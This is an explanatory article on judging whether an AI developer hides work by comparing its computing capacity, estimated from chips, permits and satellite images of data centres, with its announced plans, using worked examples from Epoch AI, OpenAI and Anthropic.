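# Computing capacity compared with stated plans as evidence of undisclosed AI development

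## Computing capacity, stated plans and undisclosed intent

Modern AI systems require very large amounts of computation, which in turn requires specialised chips, buildings to house them, electricity and cooling. Most of this infrastructure is too large to hide easily, so an outsider with no access to a developer's code or meetings can still roughly estimate its computing capacity from commercial satellite photographs of its buildings, its permits and its chip orders. A developer's stated plan is what it tells the public or a regulator its computing is for, such as a model due next year, a service for a certain number of customers or a national programme of weather research.

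If a developer has much more computing capacity than its stated plan seems to need, it may be doing, or intend to do, something it has not announced. The extra chips may instead serve customers nobody mentioned, stand idle, or await growth that the developer expects. Computing is still a better place than most to look for a discrepancy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chose it as the resource to account for because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space.

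### Chips and their uses

AI computing capacity is counted in chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or a company's own designs, such as Google's TPU. Each chip performs many simple arithmetic operations at once. One such operation is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s. Because chips differ in speed, analysts commonly convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak rate.

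A cluster is a group of chips controlled by one party, normally joined by fast links so that they can work on a single problem. A data centre is a facility that houses one or more clusters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public data on AI computing, treats buildings as one AI data centre if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The user of the hardware often does not own it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

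Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is the running of a trained model, whether for customers or for the developer's own research. Before committing to a large training run, a developer also tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The sample is only three companies, and the figures are shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Stated plans normally name models and products, and developers rarely announce failed experiments. An entirely honest announcement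 may therefore account for only a small part of a developer's research computing.

### From chips to computation

The computation that a set of chips performs follows from four quantities:

C = N × H × U × L

C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak rate of each chip in FLOP/s, L the time in seconds, and U the utilisation, which is the share of the peak rate that a real workload achieves. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, for companies that must estimate the computation used for their models. In one worked example, the developer of an image generator used A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, for 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

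N × H is capacity, which is a rate, while C is an amount of work. Capacity limits C just as a car's top speed limits how far it could have travelled last week, but determining the actual distance requires other information.

Each factor is also less simple than it looks from outside. N depends on how quickly chips are installed. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. H depends on the precision of the arithmetic. For Nvidia's H800, Denain and Wu use a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,513 trillion in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Failed jobs and time between runs reduce L.

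Utilisation is the hardest of these factors for an outsider to estimate, because it can't be inferred from buildings or invoices. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, which *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses as a realistic range for its own estimates. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a smaller language model, reports an average of about 21% in the main part of training, with a peak of 31%, and only 8% in another stage. Two honest developers with the same number of chips may therefore differ by a factor of two in the computation they get from them, so finding twice the expected capacity is only weak evidence of undisclosed development.

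The formula can raise a suspicion that ordinary research would explain. In a hypothetical case, a developer has 100,000 H100s and announces one model for the year, which needs 10^26 FLOP to train. The chips would finish the job in 29 days at 40% utilisation or 59 days at 20%, leaving at least ten months spare. But 29 to 59 days is 8% to 16% of a year, about the share of research computing that final training runs took at OpenAI and Z.ai, so the developer may be using the spare months for ordinary research.

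### Capability, activity and intention

"Undisclosed AI development" can mean at least three things, and computing capacity is not equally strong evidence of each. A developer may be able to train a model ten times larger than any it has announced (an undisclosed capability), it may be training that model now (an undisclosed activity), or its directors may have decided to begin next spring (an undisclosed intention). Capability and intention can exist separately, since a company may have spare chips without a plan for them and a government may have a firm plan before it has any chips.

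Intelligence services have long made a similar distinction. Abbot E. Smith, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1956), defined a capability as a course of action within the power of the person or thing concerned, and warned his colleagues not to confuse stating what a nation can do with predicting what it will do. He thought that prediction needed luck and divination as well as knowledge, while stating capabilities had "an element of the scientific" and could be taught.

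Capacity is direct evidence of capability in this sense. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and OpenAI probably had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A developer's stated plans do not change what its chips can do, though it also needs people and data. Capacity is even stronger evidence of what a developer cannot do. With U set at 100%, the formula gives an upper limit that better scheduling cannot raise. An observer who has counted all the chips can therefore rule out any training run above that limit, but it is difficult to be sure that none have been missed.

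Computing capacity is only indirect evidence of activity, because the same chips can train a secret model, answer customers' questions or sit idle. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used". Capacity is even less direct evidence of intent, though the inference still has some merit. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) explains, in setting out the theory of costly signals, that a statement that costs nothing could come equally from an actor with benign or malign plans. Nobody spends billions on chips without some purpose, but the spending does not show what that purpose is.

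*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) avoids the need to judge intent. It starts from the principle that any computing capacity sufficient to break an international agreement must come under control, whatever its owner means to do with it. Such controls would also cover a great many people with no bad intent, and an observer without the power to impose them still has to guess what owners intend.

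### Surplus and shortfall

The declared need is an estimated range for the computing that a stated plan requires. A surplus is capacity above the declared need that no known use explains. Leaving out known uses can make a surplus look much larger than it is. At the end of 2025 Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, while its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million. Comparing Google's chips only with DeepMind's announced models would leave more than three million unexplained. But Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and the systems that rank and recommend content take a further share. These ordinary uses account for most of the apparent surplus, and perhaps all of it. We know about them because Google discusses its business publicly. A secretive state with the same chips might have equally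 ordinary uses for them and not disclose them.

A gap between computing capacity and stated plans can also result from timing alone. Epoch AI, explaining why GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, observed that infrastructure construction had continued while training runs grew more slowly. This explains why capacity rose relative to the size of the runs without assuming a secret project.

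In the reverse case, a shortfall, known results or services seem to need more computing than the visible capacity supplies. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. If such a company's models come close to those of far richer rivals, an observer may suspect uncounted chips, but should also suspect imitation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train on them, a practice called distillation. The company may also simply be good at developing models. Epoch AI, in an essay on how developers with little computing keep up, points to new algorithms from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

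If a developer has more computing capacity than its stated plans require, the surplus raises the question of what its known chips are being used for, whereas a shortfall suggests that it has unknown chips or an undisclosed method.

### Who draws the inference, and from what

Rival states have the strongest motive to detect undisclosed AI development and the most ways to do it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should identify stockpiles of AI chips at home and abroad because they may otherwise lose all ability to restrain AI development. Rival states' intelligence services can take photographs, recruit informants and intercept communications, but outsiders can seldom check what these services claim to have found.

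The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for the largest models, may demand information from developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How much the office learns depends on what it asks for. The Commission's definition of training computation excludes exploratory research that produces only lessons for the researchers, and it allows an error of 30% either way. A developer could fully comply with a request for this figure without mentioning most of its chips. Because the figure covers a single model, anyone who compares it with a developer's total computing capacity will find a surplus in almost every case.

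Treaty inspectors would be best placed to see how computing capacity is used, since they could walk through data centres and compare what they saw with formal declarations of sites and uses. Such inspectors exist for AI only in proposals. One proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that a data centre involves many people, from researchers to air-conditioning technicians, any of whom might reveal what happens there.

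Competitors make the same estimates for commercial reasons. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, in an internal memo, estimated Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. Unlike other outsiders, a competitor knows from experience what utilisation is realistic and how much computing power experiments use, but its commercial interests may bias its estimates.

Independent researchers work from public material. A specialist in geographical intelligence interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases are enough to track the construction of the largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used such sources, along with sales records and company documents, to trace about three-quarters of the world's leading AI chips to an owner. Independent researchers can publish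 their methods, so others can correct their mistakes. However, they cannot see inside the data centres, and a company's public products will not reveal a model it uses only internally.

### The steps of the inference

Whoever the observer is, the argument from capacity to undisclosed development has to pass through the same steps:

1. Estimate the declared need, including the experiments and inference that the stated plan implies but does not mention.
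2. Measure the capacity of the data centres whose location is known.
3. Search for sites and chips that nobody has declared, and establish who uses each cluster as well as who owns it.
4. Subtract the declared need and all other known uses from the capacity, and carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to the result.
5. Ask what the type of hardware suits, and whether power draw or chip readings point to one kind of work over another.
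6. Compare a concealed project with the innocent explanations, and ask how probable the evidence would be under each.

The subtraction in step 4 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. If the estimate of need may be off by a factor of two and the estimate of capacity by a factor of one and a half, a developer that appears to have three times the computing it needs may have exactly what it needs. Errors this large are plausible. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind alone runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

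Mistakes about who uses a data centre do not average out in this way. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. An analyst who missed the agreement would calculate a surplus for xAI and a shortfall for Anthropic, and could then suspect both companies because of one mistake.

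## How much computing a stated plan requires

### What counts as a stated plan

An observer who thinks a developer has too many chips must first establish what the developer says they are for. Developers describe their plans in public announcements, investor filings, permit applications and legally required reports.

Announcements are the easiest stated plans to find and usually the vaguest. Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure, including data centres in Texas and New York, but did not disclose their exact locations or the source of their electricity, according to The Independent's *Anthropic announces $50B investment in new US data centers*. It said the investment would help it meet growing demand for Claude and keep its research at the frontier. Separately, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud business, in return for up to 5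 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity "to train and run Claude". It did not say how much of that capacity was for training and how much for running, and any estimate of the declared need depends on that split.

Investor filings deserve more trust, because investors can sue a company that misleads them, but they are not written to help outsiders count chips. Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, on October 26, 2026. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) recounts that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the confidential draft, in five amendments to it, and in the published version. A further amendment a week later put the total at $895.4 billion. The public filing named Anthropic's suppliers and many of their contracts, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026)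 found no figures in gigawatts and no breakdown by type of chip.

Each permit application describes one site. It may give the site's electrical load and backup generators precisely, which helps measure capacity. But the applicant is often a builder or a cloud company, and it rarely has to explain what its tenants will use the computers for.

### What the law makes developers report

As of late 2026, the EU has the most detailed duty to report computing, and it applies to each model separately. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, where the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches that level or the developer expects it to,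 according to PPC Land, a news site that covers technology regulation. The duty extends into the planning stage because developers allocate computing to a large run before they start it. The notification must state the estimated training computation and how the developer estimated it, according to a second PPC Land article.

The Commission may therefore learn of a large run before it begins, and learn its size in FLOP, the most useful form a stated plan can take. But the figure serves only to sort models by risk, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that the Commission regards training computation as an imperfect proxy even for that. EU energy law requires the operators of all but small data centres to report their installed IT power and electricity use. That duty falls on the operator of the building, who does not have to report what the computing is for.

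California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers do not have to report how much computing they used. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries can cover models the public does not know about, but they concern risk rather than computing. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach.

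President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to requiring the disclosures an outside observer would want. Companies had to report ongoing or planned training of the most powerful models, as well as the existence, location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they had. A cluster met the threshold if it had a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP/s in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s. The government could then have compared each company's capacity with its plans. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and no similar federal duty appears to have replaced it. Some rules require disclosure of the size of a training run and others the power of a building, but no current rule in the EU or the United States seems to require a developer to report its total capacity together with its plans for using it.

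### Converting a plan into chips

The observer must therefore work out the declared need from whatever the developer has disclosed. Each use of computing requires some number of FLOP, but different uses achieve very different utilisation, so adding up the FLOP alone would give the wrong answer. It is safer to work out how much chip time each use occupies and add those amounts:

N = Σ Cᵢ / (H × Uᵢ × L)

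This is the formula for C solved for N, where N is now the number of chips the plan requires and H and L are defined as before. Cᵢ is the computation that one use requires in the period, and Uᵢ is the utilisation that use achieves. The Σ sums the results for all uses: final training runs, experiments, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and inference. Spare capacity and future growth require additional chips.

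### Final training runs

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate for a training run is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, a computation runs forward through the model at about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A second computation then runs backward to find how each parameter should change, and takes about four. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these P is the number of active parameters.

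Most leading developers no longer publish P or D, so Epoch AI had to use wide ranges when it estimated the runs behind OpenAI's models of 2024 and early 2025. It put the language model GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the video generator Sora Turbo at 10^24 to 10^26. For GPT-4.5, it had better evidence about the cluster than about the model, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, so it worked from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the extremes gives 86 to 396 million chip-hours.

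OpenAI had already announced or released all of these models. A plan for next year's model is harder to convert into FLOP, because the developer may not have decided how large the model will be and can change the plan partway through.

### Experiments

Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent roughly 9.4 times as much on the rest of its research computing, including synthetic data and unreleased models, as on final training runs. The ratio was roughly 3.4 for MiniMax and 7.1 for Z.ai.

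Denain and Wu warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending. Spending is still the better measure here, because the observer wants to know how many chips the research occupied, and an idle or badly used chip costs as much per hour as a busy one. If the price per chip-hour was about the same for both kinds of work, the ratio of spending is also the ratio of chip time.

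The ratios are uncertain. OpenAI's figure comes from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research computing in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. If the $1 billion was the whole cost for the year, the final runs' share would rise from under 10% to about 12%; if the cost was spread over three years, the share would fall to 8%. The underlying documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are a forecast. For MiniMax, one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the estimated cost of training, and that cost could be anything from $5 million to $51 million. When Denain and Wu left out the Hailuo models, the share of final runs fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The other research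 would then have taken between about 3 and 15 times as much as the final runs, but this range is somewhat too high because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

Even with better data, it would be hard to estimate how much computing a plan requires. A training run of a given size needs a certain number of FLOP, but nothing fixes how many experiments should precede it. A developer with twice as many chips can test twice as many ideas, and probably will. The amount of experimentation therefore depends partly on the capacity that the observer is trying to explain. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from others what works. MiniMax fitted that expectation, but Z.ai did not. Three companies are too few to establish what ratio of experimentation to training is normal, or what ratio would be suspicious.

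A developer's published budget may leave this term out altogether, as DeepSeek did when it gave the cost of training its V3 model.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

After the main run, developers usually improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating an attempt takes about 2 × P FLOP per token, like any other inference, and training on it takes about 6 × P more. Because a model generates text one token at a time, much of a chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused while the chip loads data from memory.

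The FLOP count therefore understates how much chip time reinforcement learning takes. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's early reasoning models, the o-series, took between 1% and 30% of the base model's computation. If it takes 10%, and the main run achieves 40% utilisation but reinforcement learning only 5%, then reinforcement learning occupies 80% as much chip time as the main run. The right utilisation for reinforcement learning is far from settled. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix.

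Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training another model. Generating it takes about 2 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of active parameters in the generating model and D is the number of tokens it writes, including those the developer later discards. A model with one trillion active parameters that writes ten trillion tokens uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is small compared with the largest training runs. Synthetic data's share of computing may grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario, projects that a leading company will use 20% of its computing for synthetic data and 35% for experiments in 2027.

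Developers also run their own models for internal work, which outsiders can't see by looking at customers or released models. In September 2026, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how many chips this took.

### Serving customers

Inference for customers needs only the forward computation, so its cost is

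C ≈ 2 × P × T

where P is again the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens the service processes, including what customers type in. The formula leaves out some of the extra work that very long documents cause. A service that handles one trillion tokens a day with a model of 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day. On 100,000 H100s this would take 6% of the cluster at 40% utilisation and 23% at 10%. Chips designed for inference can do the same work more efficiently.

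Outsiders seldom know P or T for a commercial service, so they may try to estimate computing from revenue. Anthropic's filing shows that such estimates can be badly wrong. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and earned $1.16 billion, or 88 cents of cost for every dollar of revenue. An observer who applied that ratio to the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.29 billion, would conclude that Anthropic needed about $14.3 billion of computing to serve its customers. Its bill for all computing was $8.95 billion. The observer might have suspected that hidden chips made up the shortfall, but the cost of serving had fallen to about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

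The computing a developer needs also depends on who supplies the chips that run its models for users. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls, while Anthropic pays for the chips on which cloud companies offer Claude. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that counting these arrangements differently changes a developer's total by around 10% to 25%.

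### How two developers divided their computing

The best breakdowns of a developer's computing come from leaks and investor filings. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was the standard reference for some time, and Anthropic's filing provides a more recent comparison.

| Developer and period | All computing | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion (26%) | $5 billion (74%) |
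| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at most $1.02 billion (44%) | at least $1.20 billion (51%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most $2.38 billion (27%) | at least $5.93 billion (66%) |

The remainder in Anthropic's rows is an upper estimate for free access to Claude. Tom's Hardware derived the limits from the cost lines in the filing, because Anthropic treats its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Unlike the older estimate for OpenAI, the Anthropic figures do not separate final runs from experiments.

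Both companies spent most of their computing budget on work that their customers never saw directly. But these shares can change quickly. The share Anthropic spent on serving customers fell from as much as 44% to 27% or less in a year. This may be partly because Anthropic had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to pay, in which case the figures reflect supply rather than demand.

The filing also allows a small test of outside estimates. Epoch AI had relied on a press report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and allowed for an error of about 20% either way. The prospectus gave $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That is about 8% higher and within Epoch's margin, though the two categories may not match exactly. Outsiders seem able to find out a developer's total spending fairly accurately,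 but seem to have much more trouble finding out how the developer divides it.

### Spare capacity and growth

If demand at the busiest hour is twice the average, a service with dedicated chips needs twice as many as it would for average demand, and half of them are idle on average. A developer that pools its chips, as Anthropic does, can give them to researchers at quiet times and needs a smaller reserve. A large training run also needs spare chips to replace those that break. The observer should allow for both peak demand and spares, but should not count the same chips as both a reserve for customers and capacity for experiments.

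Growth can produce much larger discrepancies. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A developer that expects to keep growing at that rate, and orders 12 to 18 months ahead, has good reason to order enough for four to eight times its present capacity. Anyone who compares those orders with this year's models and customers will see a large surplus. OpenAI forecasts capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, compared with 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

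Contract totals overstate current computing capacity even more. Of the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed, only about $70 billion is due within 12 months. Some contracts are also firmer than others. Google and Amazon can demand their minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the chips, so some of that capacity may later sit idle simply because Anthropic overestimated its needs. But Anthropic can end its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

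A developer can be short of chips despite these orders. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had to secure $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity because demand exceeded what it had. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that its computing costs reached $9.9 billion that quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. An estimate of its needs based on the spring would have been badly out of date by the autumn.

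### A worked example

Suppose that a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and achieves 40% utilisation. In a year of 3.16 × 10^7 seconds the cluster supplies

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP

The developer has announced one training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which could train a model with one trillion active parameters on about 83 trillion tokens. The run takes about 145 days, so 60% of the year's capacity appears to be surplus. If experiments take 1.5 times as much computing as the final run, they add 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the total of 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP leaves no surplus.

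A ratio of 1.5 is low compared with the ratios of the three companies that Denain and Wu examined. With MiniMax's ratio of 3.4, the same plan would need about 175,000 chips, and with OpenAI's 9.4, more than 400,000. The observer who began with a 60% surplus would now find a shortfall, despite having learned nothing new about the developer.

The remaining terms also matter, though less. The table below gives low and high estimates for each, in days of work for the whole cluster. The estimates assume that reinforcement learning needs 10% of the main run's FLOP and that the customer-facing service described above processes one trillion tokens a day using a model with 100 billion active parameters.

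| Use of the cluster | Low assumption | Days | High assumption | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated training run | 40% utilisation | 145 | 20% utilisation | 289 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20% utilisation | 29 | 5% utilisation | 116 |
| Experiments and synthetic data | 1.5 × the 145-day run | 217 | 9.4 × the 145-day run | 1,360 |
| Serving customers | 40% utilisation | 21 | 10% utilisation | 84 |
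| Spare capacity for busy hours | none | 0 | equal to average use | 84 |
| Total | | 412 | | 1,933 |

Even the low estimates leave no spare capacity in a 365-day year, and the high estimates would require more than five such clusters. The true range is probably narrower, because the errors are unlikely to all fall on the same side. Experiments account for three-quarters of the difference between the two totals, so better information about the size of the announced model would hardly help. The 30% error that the Commission allows in a notification would move the 145 days to somewhere between 101 and 188, while the estimates for experiments differ by more than 1,100 days. The most useful question to ask the developer would be how it divides its chip time between final runs and everything else.

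Different conventions for rating a chip's speed can distort the estimated supply of computing by about as much as the utilisation of the main run can. The example uses about 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100, its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as high. If the developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the cluster supplies about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and there is again a surplus of about 50%, even after counting the experiments.

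The date of the count also matters. The example assumes 100,000 chips from January to December. If the developer had a quarter of that capacity in January and grew steadily to 100,000 chips by December, the cluster would have done about 54% as much work. The apparent surplus after the announced run would then be 27% instead of 60%, before any allowance for experiments. For a fast-growing developer, multiplying the December count by a full year will nearly always produce an apparent surplus.

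### Plans that fit any capacity

The example so far has assumed that the plan includes a number, but most plans don't. If the 5 GW in Anthropic's agreement with Amazon were IT power, and all of it ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, the capacity would be about 3.8 million H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate. Under the example's assumptions, that is enough for nearly a hundred training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP every year. The stated purpose is to train and run Claude, which is compatible with one such run or with all of them, so an observer could never find that the capacity exceeded the plan. This vagueness is not evidence against Anthropic, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their plans vague and do not yet know much of what they will research.

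An inflated plan also reduces the surplus that an outsider can find, because it raises the declared need. A developer may exaggerate its expected growth to impress investors, discourage rivals or reserve electricity before others can. A developer that wanted to conceal a project could do so easily by announcing a larger service than it expected to run and using the difference. Nobody could disprove the forecast at the time, and missing it later would not prove deception, since honest companies miss their forecasts too.

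Inference is the easiest part of an inflated plan to check, because serving customers generates revenue and usage data. Anthropic's serving costs have fallen, however, so estimating chips from revenue requires recent data. Claims about research are much harder to test, because a developer can attribute any number of chips to experiments, and an outsider can compare that number only with the ratios of a few other companies.

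Observers therefore learn most from a plan that is specific enough to be proved wrong. If a developer tells a regulator that it will train one model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP by June, the regulator can expect the training to occupy the cluster in the example for about 145 days and to produce a model with roughly the ability expected from that much computing. If no model appears, the regulator can ask what the chips were used for instead. The developer may have a good explanation, such as a failed run or a decision not to release the model, and it will have records that could support that explanation.

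## Measuring the capacity of a known data centre

Once an observer knows where a data centre is, measuring its capacity is easier than estimating what a developer's plans require. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the machines that remove this heat usually stand outside the building or on its roof, where a satellite can photograph them. Epoch AI counts these machines, estimates how much power they could support, and works out from that how many chips the building could hold.

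Companies may state a data centre's size as facility power, which is all the electricity it can draw, or as IT power, which is the part that reaches the computers. Vantage, which is building a data centre for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, gives its size as 1.4 GW of IT power, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the same site at about 2 GW of facility power. An observer who mistook the 2 GW for IT power would overestimate the number of chips the site can hold by about 43%.

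### From cooling equipment to chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. The analyst then has to identify the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans, whereas cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few much larger ones. Counting the fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

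To convert the count into power, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a unit's type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans to predict how much heat it can remove. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building listed the flow of water through the towers, which corresponds to about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

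Cooling equipment removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from computers, so its capacity lies between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI calculates both:

IT power = (cooling per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat that does not come from the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, and peak PUE is that ratio at full capacity. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

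The last conversion is from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Power per chip depends on the chip model, which satellite images can't show. If nobody has disclosed the model, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, allowing one quarter between the sale of a chip and its installation. For a Microsoft data centre running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

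Permits and company statements can be used to check the result. Most backup generators burn diesel, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of its generators. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power, but some of the largest AI data centres now have far less backup than they would need to run at full load. A permit also records what a company planned, perhaps years earlier, which may not match what an image shows on the ground.

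### Eight buildings in Abilene

The most advanced site of Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, is in Abilene, Texas. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. Crusoe, which built the site, reported 103 MW of IT power per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Dividing facility power by IT power gives 1.43, close to the default PUE.

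To convert 103 MW into a number of chips, an observer needs the power used per chip. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX, now the parent company of xAI, disclosed in its S-1 that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at another site used about 210 MW. That is 1.91 kilowatts (kW) per chip including its share of the server, or 2.18 kW after multiplying by 1.14 for IT overhead. At that rate, 103 MW supports about 47,000 chips. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 per building, so the estimate would be about 5% too low.

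Guessing the wrong chip would cause a much larger error. Each building in Abilene supplies about 127,000 H100-equivalents. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an actual H100 uses about 1.4 kW of IT power. An observer who assumed that Oracle had installed H100s would therefore estimate 74,000 chips per building and miss more than 40% of its computing capacity.

It is also harder to establish when each building began work than how large it is. Epoch AI's dates rest on evidence of very uneven quality:

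| Date | Buildings working | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Completion date in a state filing |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Oracle's statement that 200 MW was working in April, plus a month |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's report to investors |
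| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Comparison with the progress of building 3 |

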